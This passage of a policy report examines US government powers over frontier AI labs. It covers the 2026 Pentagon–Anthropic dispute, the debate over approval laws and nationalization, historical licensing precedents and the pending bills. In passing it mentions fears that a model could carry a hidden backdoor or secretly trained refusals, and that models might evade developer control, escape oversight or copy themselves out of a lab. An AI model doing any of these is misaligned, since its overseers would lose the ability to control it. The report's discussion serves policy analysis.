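In 2026 the Pentagon threatened or used several of these powers against Anthropic within a week. Defence and intelligence agencies had been using the company's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes in detail what followed. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them.

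The Pentagon originally accepted the terms and gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025, it asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude on a new military platform. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to add similar language to all its AI contracts. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal decisions without human control. It also argued that a promise to keep surveillance within the law wasn't enough, because AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

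The Pentagon held that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military uses its tools. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had suggested that officials could call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that, in general, a supplier who can withhold critical technology or put conditions on it creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. This is a fair point, and it gives the government a good reason to buy from another supplier.

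On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without. Some senators called the position "incoherent and extreme", according to Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026).

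Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have threatened Anthropic's research as well as its sales, because Anthropic trains its models on computers rented from Amazon and Google, which both work for the military. But *Anthropic Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a note to contractors from the law firm Willkie, concluded that the wider ban went beyond what section 3252 allows. The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, covered only the Pentagon's systems. Quartz (2026) reported that no American company had received the designation before.

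Michael gave the official justification in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, perhaps through a hidden backdoor. Yet Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing "I think we are very close here", which seems inconsistent with suspecting Anthropic of sabotage. By mid-April, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos.

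A more serious version of the Pentagon's concern is that Anthropic might secretly train a future model to refuse certain work. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, but the tests could miss a well-hidden behaviour. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar raise the same difficulty about secret loyalties. The Pentagon could still have dealt with this risk by ending the contract.

As of early December 2026, the dispute is unresolved. A California judge ruled the section 3252 designation and the wider ban unlawful in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the separate section 4713 designation by two votes to one in September (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The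 request was apparently still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would grant it. The Pentagon seems to have dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act once it chose the designation, so no court has decided whether that Act could force a lab to change its terms.

### Would a narrow approval law add much?

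A president who wants to hurt a particular company already has many ways to do it, and withholding a new permit would be just one more. So it is partly right that a narrow approval law would add little danger.

But no existing power clearly lets an official bar a lab's American staff from training a model, or using it internally, until the government agrees. Export controls depend on who receives the technology, emergency economic powers require a foreign interest, and a designation affects only sales. The allocation power in Title I of the Defense Production Act comes closest, but using it this way would require an untested reading of the Act and a formal finding about scarcity. An approval law would fill this gap, so it would add more to the government's power over internal work than to its power over releases, which officials delayed in June without such a law.

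A narrow law might not stay narrow, either. Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to mobilize industry for war. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026), from the Cato Institute, describes the law today as a general-purpose tool that presidents of both parties use to subsidize favoured industries. Recent uses include clean energy under Biden and natural gas under Trump. These were mostly subsidies, which companies welcome, so they are weaker evidence that a power to refuse permission would spread the same way.

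### Dramatic powers and routine ones

One could also conclude the opposite, that an approval law would be more dangerous than the existing powers because it would be routine and easy to use. The dispute with Anthropic shows how much difficulty the dramatic powers can cause the government. Anthropic filed two lawsuits, and in the Washington case alone it had support from 149 former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The military also had to start replacing what had until recently been the only AI system in its classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*. Even then, Anthropic hadn't agreed to the Pentagon's terms.

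An official who delays an approval faces almost none of these consequences, because there is no announcement for senators to attack. A lab might receive a compulsory order under Title I once, if ever, but if it needed approval before using each new model internally, it could need the government's consent several times a year.

Forcing a lab to comply can also destroy what the government wants from it. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former employee of a frontier lab, imagines the Pentagon compelling a lab to hand over a model and then to retrain it. The first model is out of date within months. Senior researchers leave over the retraining, investors worry about political risk, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier. This is a thought experiment, and pressure short of compulsion doesn't have to end this way, since Anthropic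 kept releasing leading models throughout its dispute. But if jhallard is even partly right, a government that wants a lab to stay productive has good reason to prefer a quieter form of pressure.

The weakness of this argument is that the government can already pressure labs fairly easily. Rozenshtein observed at the time that Hegseth only needed to make a threat credible enough to change a company's behaviour, and didn't need to win in court. Other leading labs had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. The request to delay GPT-5.6 took the government even less effort.

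Informal pressure works best on things officials can see, such as a contract or a planned launch. They can't easily ask a lab to hold back an internal model they have never heard of, but under an approval law they would learn about each one. For work inside the lab, the worry that approval would give the government a routine means of control is therefore more convincing than the reassurance that it already has broad powers.

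How much an approval law would add to the danger depends on what Congress does about the government's older powers. If Congress only adds an approval requirement, an agency with no lawful reason to refuse a model could approve it and let another department restrict it with an export-control letter. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and access to the courts for any government restriction on a model, whichever law the government uses. A statute that did this could leave labs better protected than they are now. Congress could also strengthen labs' position under *Youngstown* by listing the only grounds on which the government may stop their internal work. A president who claimed an inherent power to stop it on other grounds would then be acting against Congress's wishes, as Truman was. This wouldn't help against a president who relied on another statute, so Congress would have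 to narrow those statutes too.

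## Does government approval lead towards nationalization or away from it?

An approval law would give the government a routine way to stop work inside a lab, which it mostly lacks today. Some people fear this would be a step towards a government takeover of the labs. Others think a takeover is more likely if officials have no orderly way to stop a dangerous project. In the closest American precedents, licensing didn't lead the government to buy or seize the companies it licensed, but it did give officials lasting influence over what broadcasters produced.

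### The two causal claims

One claim is that approval would prepare the government to take over AI labs. An approval agency has to hire people who understand frontier models. Its inspectors learn how a lab works and may get copies of its models. Officials get used to giving the lab instructions, and its managers get used to following them. A government that wanted to run the lab would need all of this. Approval also makes officials partly responsible for the results. If a model they approved causes a disaster, the public will blame them, and they will want tighter control over the next model.

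The opposite claim is that approval would remove the best excuse for nationalization. Suppose officials learn that a lab is about to train a model that its own staff consider dangerous. If the officials can order a pause, they can deal with the danger without taking over the company. Otherwise, they may use whatever power they can find, however drastic.

*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, supports both claims. It predicts that US control will grow in stages, starting with reporting and testing, then conditional permission for some training runs and releases, and finally classified work and government-directed use of labs' computing power. It expects nationalization to become a serious option only if those stages fail or there is a crisis. An approval requirement would fall in the middle of this sequence. But the essay also warns that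 the main danger in the US is leaving labs too much autonomy until a crisis forces a rushed and legally improvised intervention.

The two claims can both be true, because approval could make emergencies rarer and takeovers easier. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 20% chance of an AI emergency over some period and a 30% chance that the government would respond to one by taking over a lab. The risk of a takeover is 6%. Now suppose an approval law halves the chance of an emergency to 10%, but the government is better prepared, so the chance of a takeover in an emergency rises to 50%. The overall risk falls to 5%. If the law reduced the chance of an emergency only to 15%, the risk would rise to 7.5%. Nobody knows the real numbers, so this example can't settle whether approval raises or lowers the risk. The answer depends partly on how many emergencies approval prevents, since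 even an approval process that prevents few gives the government staff and access that could make a takeover easier.

Some emergencies are also beyond the reach of any approval agency. The Cairo Review essay lists four events that could push Washington towards much deeper control:

| Trigger | What an approval requirement could change |
|---|---|
| A model crosses a widely recognized danger threshold | Officials could stop the model without a takeover, though their own tests might be what raises the alarm |
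| The government learns too late of a major training run or jump in ability | Officials would probably hear in time, unless the lab hid the work |
| The military comes to depend on frontier models | Very little |
| A rival country makes a breakthrough | Very little, and people might blame the approval process for slowing American labs |

The events of June 2026 partly support the second claim. The Commerce Department had no agreed procedure for a disputed release, so it fell back on export controls. The Cairo Review predicts that disputes like this will produce more government powers, because it is now clear that nobody has settled who decides. However, better information might not have prevented the episode, since by one account the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release. Although officials believed they faced a security emergency and had few suitable tools, they didn't try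 to take over Anthropic.

### Gradual control or a government project?

Seizing a lab outright would be expensive and slow. Some frontier labs belong to companies worth over a trillion dollars, which have built their AI work into cloud services and consumer products. A buyout would also raise questions about compensation, liability and competition law. Officials could get much of what they want by combining cheaper measures, such as resident inspectors, security clearances for researchers, board seats and approval for large training runs. This is the basic case for expecting soft nationalization, in which the government adds measures as its security worries grow and turns to ownership only as a last resort.

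On this view, an approval requirement is both a step towards state control and a substitute for state ownership. The argument depends on legal and financial obstacles deterring the government from taking ownership. Those obstacles might seem minor if officials believed that a lab was about to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted roughly this in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project* in 2024. He expected some form of government project to build human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. It could stop short of literal nationalization, with the labs more or less voluntarily merging into a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, on terms like those the Pentagon has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars.

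Aschenbrenner argues that the government must get involved because private companies can't protect model weights from a determined Chinese intelligence service. He also thinks that chief executives shouldn't command what could be the most powerful military technology in the world, and that a superintelligent system might let one of them overthrow the government. He considers regulation too slow for a year in which the situation changes every week and officials have to make life-or-death decisions on ambiguous evidence. On this view, the technology itself leads to a government project. An approval agency could neither cause nor prevent the project, though the people it trained might make the project less chaotic. He would rather the government stepped in early, because a late intervention would leave no time to secure the labs.

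Aschenbrenner's political predictions have so far done worse than his technical ones. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach) checked them in May 2026 and found no merger of labs, no trillions from Congress and no coordinated coalition of democracies. The deadline is still one or two years away, so this verdict is provisional. But by then the US government had seen models it considered a serious security risk and had responded with testing agreements, which is some evidence for the gradual version.

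A government-owned AI project would still need approval gates. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether the government should centralize AI development, but proposes ways to do so more safely. Under the proposal, Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or reject important decisions, such as training a new model or giving a system wider permissions. At formal checkpoints, the project's staff would have to present a safety case, an argument with evidence that the next step is safe enough. Technical staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause, and the board would limit how far AI systems could automate the research.

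Others propose much the same gates for private labs, but in a government project the board and the developers would all work for the same government, which would probably be in a hurry to beat its rivals. A private lab and a public regulator at least have different interests, so each has some reason to expose the other's mistakes. Hastings-Woodhouse also notes that the government might be able to create such a project without owning anything, by using the Defense Production Act's untested allocation power to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model.

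### A bill that mentions nationalization

In September 2025, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill called the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Section 5(b)(8) would require a new testing programme in the Department of Energy to develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", to prevent or manage superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise".

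The clause has the department develop proposals but doesn't authorize anyone to take over a company. Congress would have to pass another law before the government could act on the proposals. The bill also gives the Secretary of Energy no power to refuse a model because of its test results, although Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* refers to "pre-market approvals". A developer must take part in the programme and hand over information on request, or face a fine of at least $1 million a day. If it complies, it may release the model even if the tests go badly.

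The bill also restricts only "deployment", which it defines as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody. A lab could therefore use a model internally indefinitely without breaking the ban on deployment. The duty to provide information starts earlier, because the bill counts a company as a developer once it takes steps to begin a covered training run.

Even so, this bill is the clearest example of how approval might prepare for a takeover. A single office could demand a lab's code, training data and model weights, and would also draft the plans for nationalizing it. The sponsors could reply that a plan written calmly, alongside milder alternatives, is better than one improvised in a crisis. Congress would receive the department's recommendations within 360 days and an update every year. Both views are reasonable. Congress could keep most of the benefit and reduce the danger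 by giving the planning to an office with no access to the weights.

The Cairo Review essay reports that the same phrase about nationalization appears in a more recent draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, and interprets this as a sign of contingency planning.

### Ownership for other reasons

In 2026 most public proposals for government ownership of AI companies had little to do with approval. On 5 June, three days after signing the order on voluntary testing, President Trump said the government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reported that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In July, Sam Altman was reportedly suggesting that the leading companies each give 5% of their shares to a US sovereign fund (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026).

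Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill that would make the largest AI companies pay a one-time 50% tax in shares, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Newsday reports that the bill would apply once a company's annual AI sales reached $200 million. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and use them to block decisions it considered harmful. The president would nominate its members from a list that Congress provides, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders argues that AI companies built their models on humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share the resulting wealth and control.

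Others call for full nationalization. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't control. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes that, if the two companies fail financially, the government run their research like a national laboratory and their services like a utility. In March, Palantir's chief executive predicted that the government would nationalize the technology if Silicon Valley took people's jobs and let down the military, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

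An approval requirement wouldn't meet any of these demands, which are about money, jobs, corporate power and military supply. It might slightly weaken Ackerman's argument by showing that the government can restrain a dangerous private company. But pressure for public ownership grew in a year when the United States had no approval law, so the pressure doesn't depend on one.

Public ownership could also weaken an existing approval requirement. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* objects that a public stake would give the government a reason to favour the companies. In the earlier invented example, a 30-day hold costs a lab $600 million. If the public owned half the lab, the public's fund would bear about $300 million of that loss, and the hold would reduce the dividends that voters had been promised. An agency would need a lot of independence to ignore this.

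Adam Thierer, writing for the free-market R Street Institute in June 2026, rejects every version of public ownership, from Sanders's plan to "partnerships" between labs and the White House. He argues that officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support, and that companies would then compete for political favour. His best example is the government's golden share in US Steel, which the Trump administration used to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The closure was a business decision with at most a loose connection to national security, so the case shows how quickly officials can find new uses for a veto.

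Thierer's history of regulation, however, includes an industry that needed government permission for its most basic decisions but was never nationalized. For four decades the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which routes American airlines could fly and what they could charge. Alfred Kahn, the economist President Carter chose to run the board in the 1970s, concluded that the airlines had captured it so thoroughly that the government should abolish it, and Congress did. Thierer accepts generally applicable regulation as an alternative to public ownership, so he isn't arguing that regulation inevitably leads to public ownership.

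### Nuclear energy: from ownership to licences

People in AI policy most often compare AI to nuclear energy. In his June essay, Amodei writes that the most powerful AI systems may eventually resemble weaponizable nuclear materials and need stricter rules than the aviation-style ones he proposes for now. In the nuclear case, the American government was first the owner and only later a licensor.

The army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Congress transferred the project's work to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act also gave the government ownership of all fissionable material and nearly all the plants that produced it. Companies took part as contractors, and General Electric, for instance, ran the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington state.

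Eight years later, Congress partly reversed this with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private companies build and own reactors if they got a licence from the commission. The government kept its monopoly on weapons, and until 1964 it also owned the fuel. Utilities then built a large private industry under this system. Companies still need federal permission to build and run a reactor, but the government hasn't used that power to nationalize the industry.

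Government approval can lead away from nationalization. A government that would never leave a dangerous technology entirely to private companies may let them own it if officials can inspect their work and refuse approval. This supports the idea that a working approval process makes ownership less attractive to the state. It doesn't show that approval prevents a takeover in an emergency, because the government already owned the technology when the Second World War ended.

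An important difference from atomic energy is that private investors have paid for the frontier AI labs, and the government would have to compensate them if it took over the labs. In 1946 there was hardly any private nuclear industry for Congress to seize, because taxpayers had paid for the atomic plants. Civilian and military uses are also much harder to separate in AI. A power station and a bomb are different objects, and most reactor fuel can't be used in a bomb without further processing. But a single AI model can both write ordinary software and find vulnerabilities in a foreign network, so Congress couldn't simply keep control of the dangerous uses and license the rest.

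The Atomic Energy Commission had a conflict of interest, because Congress had told it to both promote and regulate nuclear power. Critics said it neglected safety, and in 1974 Congress split it up and gave licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The same problem could arise if the government owned shares in the labs whose models it approved.

### The telephone takeover of 1918

In July 1918, during the First World War and with telegraph workers threatening to strike, the US Congress authorized President Wilson to take over the country's privately owned telephone and telegraph systems. He did so at the start of August and put Albert Burleson, the postmaster general, in charge of them. Burleson had long wanted the Post Office to own them, and the war made a takeover possible.

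The takeover gave the government temporary control of AT&T, the dominant telephone company, but not ownership. Shareholders kept their shares, and the government agreed to pay the company enough to cover its interest and usual dividends. AT&T's managers continued to run the network. Burleson raised prices and introduced a charge for connecting a new telephone, and the Supreme Court ruled in June 1919 that state regulators couldn't stop him. The government had become unpopular with customers and with some of the operators, who went on strike in New England in April 1919. Congress returned the system to its owners at the end of July 1919, after exactly a year.

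The wartime takeover of the telephone companies gives little support to the claim that regulation leads to nationalization, or to the claim that it prevents it. The companies were already regulated, since many states controlled local rates and the federal Interstate Commerce Commission had had power over interstate rates since 1910. This didn't stop the takeover, but it didn't lay the groundwork for it either. The government used the Post Office, which had no experience of running a telephone network, and relied on the company's own managers. The takeover came about because of a war, a labour dispute and a senior official who already wanted control. A modern approval agency could have done little about any of these.

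The workforce is the main reason to expect a government takeover of an AI lab to go differently from the 1918 takeover. In 1918 the government could control the wires and exchanges and keep most of the people who ran them, and a network that went a year without improvement was still useful. A lab's value depends on researchers who can leave and on models that soon become obsolete, as the thought experiment by jhallard illustrates. This should make a sensible government more reluctant to seize a lab, but it might not deter a panicked government or one that only wanted to stop the lab's work.

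### Broadcasting: influence without ownership

Radio and television provide the strongest historical evidence that approval can lead to state control. The Radio Act of 1927 forbade censorship but required every station to hold a federal licence, which lasted three years at most. The Federal Radio Commission, and after 1934 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), could refuse to renew a licence if the station didn't serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity".

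The commission soon began to judge content anyway. In 1930 it refused to renew the licence of John Brinkley, a Kansas broadcaster who prescribed his own medicines over the air to people he had never examined. The following year it closed the station of Robert Shuler, a Los Angeles preacher who attacked local officials, Catholics and Jews. Federal judges upheld both decisions, reasoning that refusing a renewal wasn't censorship. Many people would have sympathized with the commission about Brinkley, but the precedent also covered Shuler, whose offence was mostly what he said.

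Later officials often got results by threatening stations rather than closing them. After the *Washington Post* reported on the Watergate scandal, allies of President Nixon challenged the licences of two Florida television stations owned by the paper's parent company. The company kept both stations but had to pay to defend the licences. Thierer's recent example is Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, who has threatened broadcasters' licences over their Iran war coverage and their late-night hosts' jokes.

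The government has never nationalized commercial broadcasting in nearly a century of licensing it. It had little to gain from a takeover, since it could already influence the stations while their owners paid to run them. This fits the prediction that governments will stop at soft nationalization. It also shows that anyone who counted only takeovers would badly underestimate how much control an approval power can create.

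The comparison with broadcasting has limits. Under the licensing law, officials had to judge the public interest, which is vague, whereas an AI law could list specific dangers. Stations also used scarce public airwaves, which gave judges a reason to accept more control than they would have allowed over newspapers. Labs use no such public resource. In two other respects, labs would be more exposed to government pressure. A station renewed its licence every few years, but a lab might need approval for several models in a single year. Listeners could also hear a station become more cautious, whereas nobody outside a lab would notice such a change in an internal model.

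### China's labs

China combines an approval system with strong state influence over companies that remain private. Public AI services must register and pass a security assessment, but the government also has other tools. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and gained one of the subsidiary's three board seats. The state can also direct computing power and government contracts to companies that cooperate, and set the technical standards companies must meet.

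The Cairo Review calls this arrangement "state steering" and argues that it makes formal nationalization less necessary. Chinese labs depend on talented young engineers, commercial customers and open research communities. If the government took over a leading lab and its best people left, the lab could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power. China's 2025 law on the private economy reaffirmed that private companies are an important part of the country's system. In a serious crisis, Beijing would probably first tighten licensing, increase party influence inside the lab and require government access to its models, and would expropriate the lab only if these measures failed.

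This is evidence that a government with enough influence has less reason to own the companies, but much weaker evidence that approval creates the influence. The Communist Party had power over private companies long before it regulated algorithms, and it would still have that power if it abolished the registration rules. According to the Cairo Review essay, China might gradually steer its labs until they lose their energy, while the United States might do too little and then intervene clumsily.

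Chinese AI companies have stayed within months of the frontier under an approval system, which gives some reassurance that approval needn't ruin a lab. But they have done so partly by copying American work, and China's rules leave research comparatively free. The generative AI measures of 2023 apply to services offered to the public and exempt systems that a company only develops or uses internally. An American law that required consent for internal training or research automation would therefore regulate a stage of development that China's best-known approval system exempts.

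## How narrowly can an approval power be drawn?

China limits its approval power over generative AI by excluding internal work. A law meant to cover internal work can't use that limit, so it has to be worded carefully in six other places: which companies it covers, which risks count, what allows the government to act, what the government may order, what it may never demand, and whether officials can get around the law by using another one. Loose wording in any of these can allow state control. It probably does the most harm in the rules on orders and on the use of other laws, because officials who can attach any condition to a model can run the lab, which is worse than wrongly stopping a model because they misjudged its danger.

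### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The oldest is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and other House members introduced it on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte hasn't formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues call the revision the least prescriptive of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards. They don't mention whether it keeps the July bill's detailed section on emergency orders. That section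 is still the most carefully worded attempt at a narrow power over internal AI work, so this report examines it closely using the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two House Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

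| Bill | What sets off government action | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Suspend or restrict development, deployment or internal use |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | A dangerous model | Block the model |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Failure to meet government safety standards, or an immediate danger | Test models before internal use, block releases, limit growth in capabilities, require human oversight |
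| MONITOR Act | A lab's plan to release an advanced model | Approve or refuse the release |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nothing, because the duty is permanent | Make developers keep the ability to slow or shut down their systems |

The bills differ most in what happens when officials do nothing. Under the July FRONTIER text, a lab can carry on until the Secretary of Commerce orders it to stop. Under MONITOR, a lab can't release a model without approval, so an official can hold up the release by not answering. But MONITOR's requirement applies to release, while the SAFE draft goes much further into the lab's own work.

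Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, the same day as FRONTIER. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). This requirement would be useful alongside any of the other bills, since a stop order achieves nothing if the lab can't carry it out, but it would also make abusive orders easier to carry out.

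### Who is covered

The July FRONTIER text covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. An emergency order can apply to any of these companies. Heavier duties depend on a company's revenues and AI development spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion. A "very large" one has revenues above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion, and must also hire a licensed private assessor.

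An earlier version from June applied only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That would have exempted a lab with rich investors and no products, the kind of lab that does all its work internally. The July text fixed this by dropping the revenue test for the basic category.

Officials may raise these thresholds but not lower them, so a hostile official cannot extend the law to a small company that has annoyed the government. As computing gets cheaper, officials can raise the thresholds to release companies whose models no longer count as advanced. They must make any change by public regulation, and it takes effect at least 180 days after publication.

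However, the July text doesn't lower its threshold as algorithms improve. Stix and colleagues used an estimate that algorithms become three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a lab could match a 10²⁶-operation model after two years with a ninth of the computation, about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The new model would be just as dangerous, but the law wouldn't cover it until Congress passed an amendment.

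The Ban Superintelligence Act would use permits with an adjustable threshold. If officials can lower such a threshold, they can keep up with better algorithms, but they can also decide who has to ask for permission. A published formula could solve most of this problem. For example, the threshold might fall each year by a measured rate of algorithmic progress, for every company at once. Officials would still have some influence over the measurement, but they couldn't easily use that influence against one lab.

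### Which risks count

In the July text, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways: by giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon beyond what is publicly available; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime, such as murder or theft, if a person did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

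This list rules out many of the abuses that Loesel and others fear. An official couldn't lawfully stop a model because it disagreed with federal policy. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage, so officials couldn't use a market panic as a reason to act.

The bill still doesn't define how likely a disaster has to be before the risk is "material". An official could apply the word to a one-in-a-thousand chance, while a lab could reserve it for something like one in ten. The damage threshold is also hard to apply to repeated smaller harms. If a model carried out ten cyberattacks that each caused $200 million of damage, the total would be $2 billion, but no single attack would cross the threshold. The Secretary would have to argue that the whole campaign was one incident. The June version had no single-incident rule, so it was better at catching slow or repeated harm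 but also easier to stretch.

The list also leaves out two of the main dangers inside labs. The first is research automation, which the Secretary could stop only on evidence of one of the listed harms. The second is the corporate coup that Stix and colleagues describe. The list mostly misses it because an executive who directs an AI system to manipulate politicians is overseeing the system, and the system isn't evading anyone's control. Congress could add "threats to democratic government" to the list, but a president could easily apply that phrase to a lab that helped the opposition.

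Another exclusion favours the government itself, because risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government" don't count as catastrophic. The Secretary could therefore find it harder to stop a dangerous use of a model by the military than the same use by a company. This might slightly encourage labs to do risky work under government contracts.

Other proposals use broader standards. In September, senators discussed a "duty of care" that would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a lab was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators also wanted the government to have the power to block models. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks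 stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

Judges have long experience deciding what is reasonable, usually after someone has been hurt. A reasonableness standard would be much less helpful to a lab that needs to know today whether it may start using a model. The lab could send the Secretary extensive evidence and still be told that a reasonable company would have done one more test.

There is a serious case for a broad power, though. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups, from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September to ask for binding standards set by the government instead of by companies. They pointed to models that had escaped human oversight, and asked for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. A list of dangers that Congress writes now will probably miss the next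 unexpected one, since few people would have listed a shared message board for AI agents before OpenAI found one in its own training.

The narrowest proposal is a draft bill circulated by the AI lab Anthropic. It would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which summarizes Politico's reporting. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

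That may be true, because the government can now improvise, as it did with export controls in June. Whether losing this ability would be harmful depends partly on how dangerous Fable 5 was. Anthropic has an obvious interest in limiting a power that the government used against it. But if a law added a narrow approval power and left the improvised powers in place, the government's power over AI developers would still be broad in practice.

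### What allows the government to act

The July text requires the Secretary to make a written finding, with the facts and main reasons, that a lab's work on a model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's definitions weaken this requirement. They define an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance of harm. On a literal reading, then, only the chance has to exist now, and the harm itself could be years away.

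Suppose evaluators think a model has a 2% chance of helping someone build a biological weapon within three years. That risk is present today, so it would arguably qualify as "imminent". A court might give the word its ordinary meaning and disagree. Congress could settle the question by requiring that the harm be likely within a stated number of days.

The bill also requires a technical assessment before the finding, but only if the Secretary "has published methods" that are relevant, so a Secretary can avoid the assessment by publishing none. Making publication a condition of using the power would be better. The Secretary must also consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but appoints that official and may ignore the advice.

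A provisional order can last up to 45 days and needs only a "preliminary determination", without the full finding or any technical assessment. The sponsors presumably included this so that the Secretary could act quickly in an emergency, such as a model copying itself out of a lab. But the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in June and July each lasted less than 45 days, and both changed a major launch. An official who wants leverage may therefore need nothing more than a provisional order.

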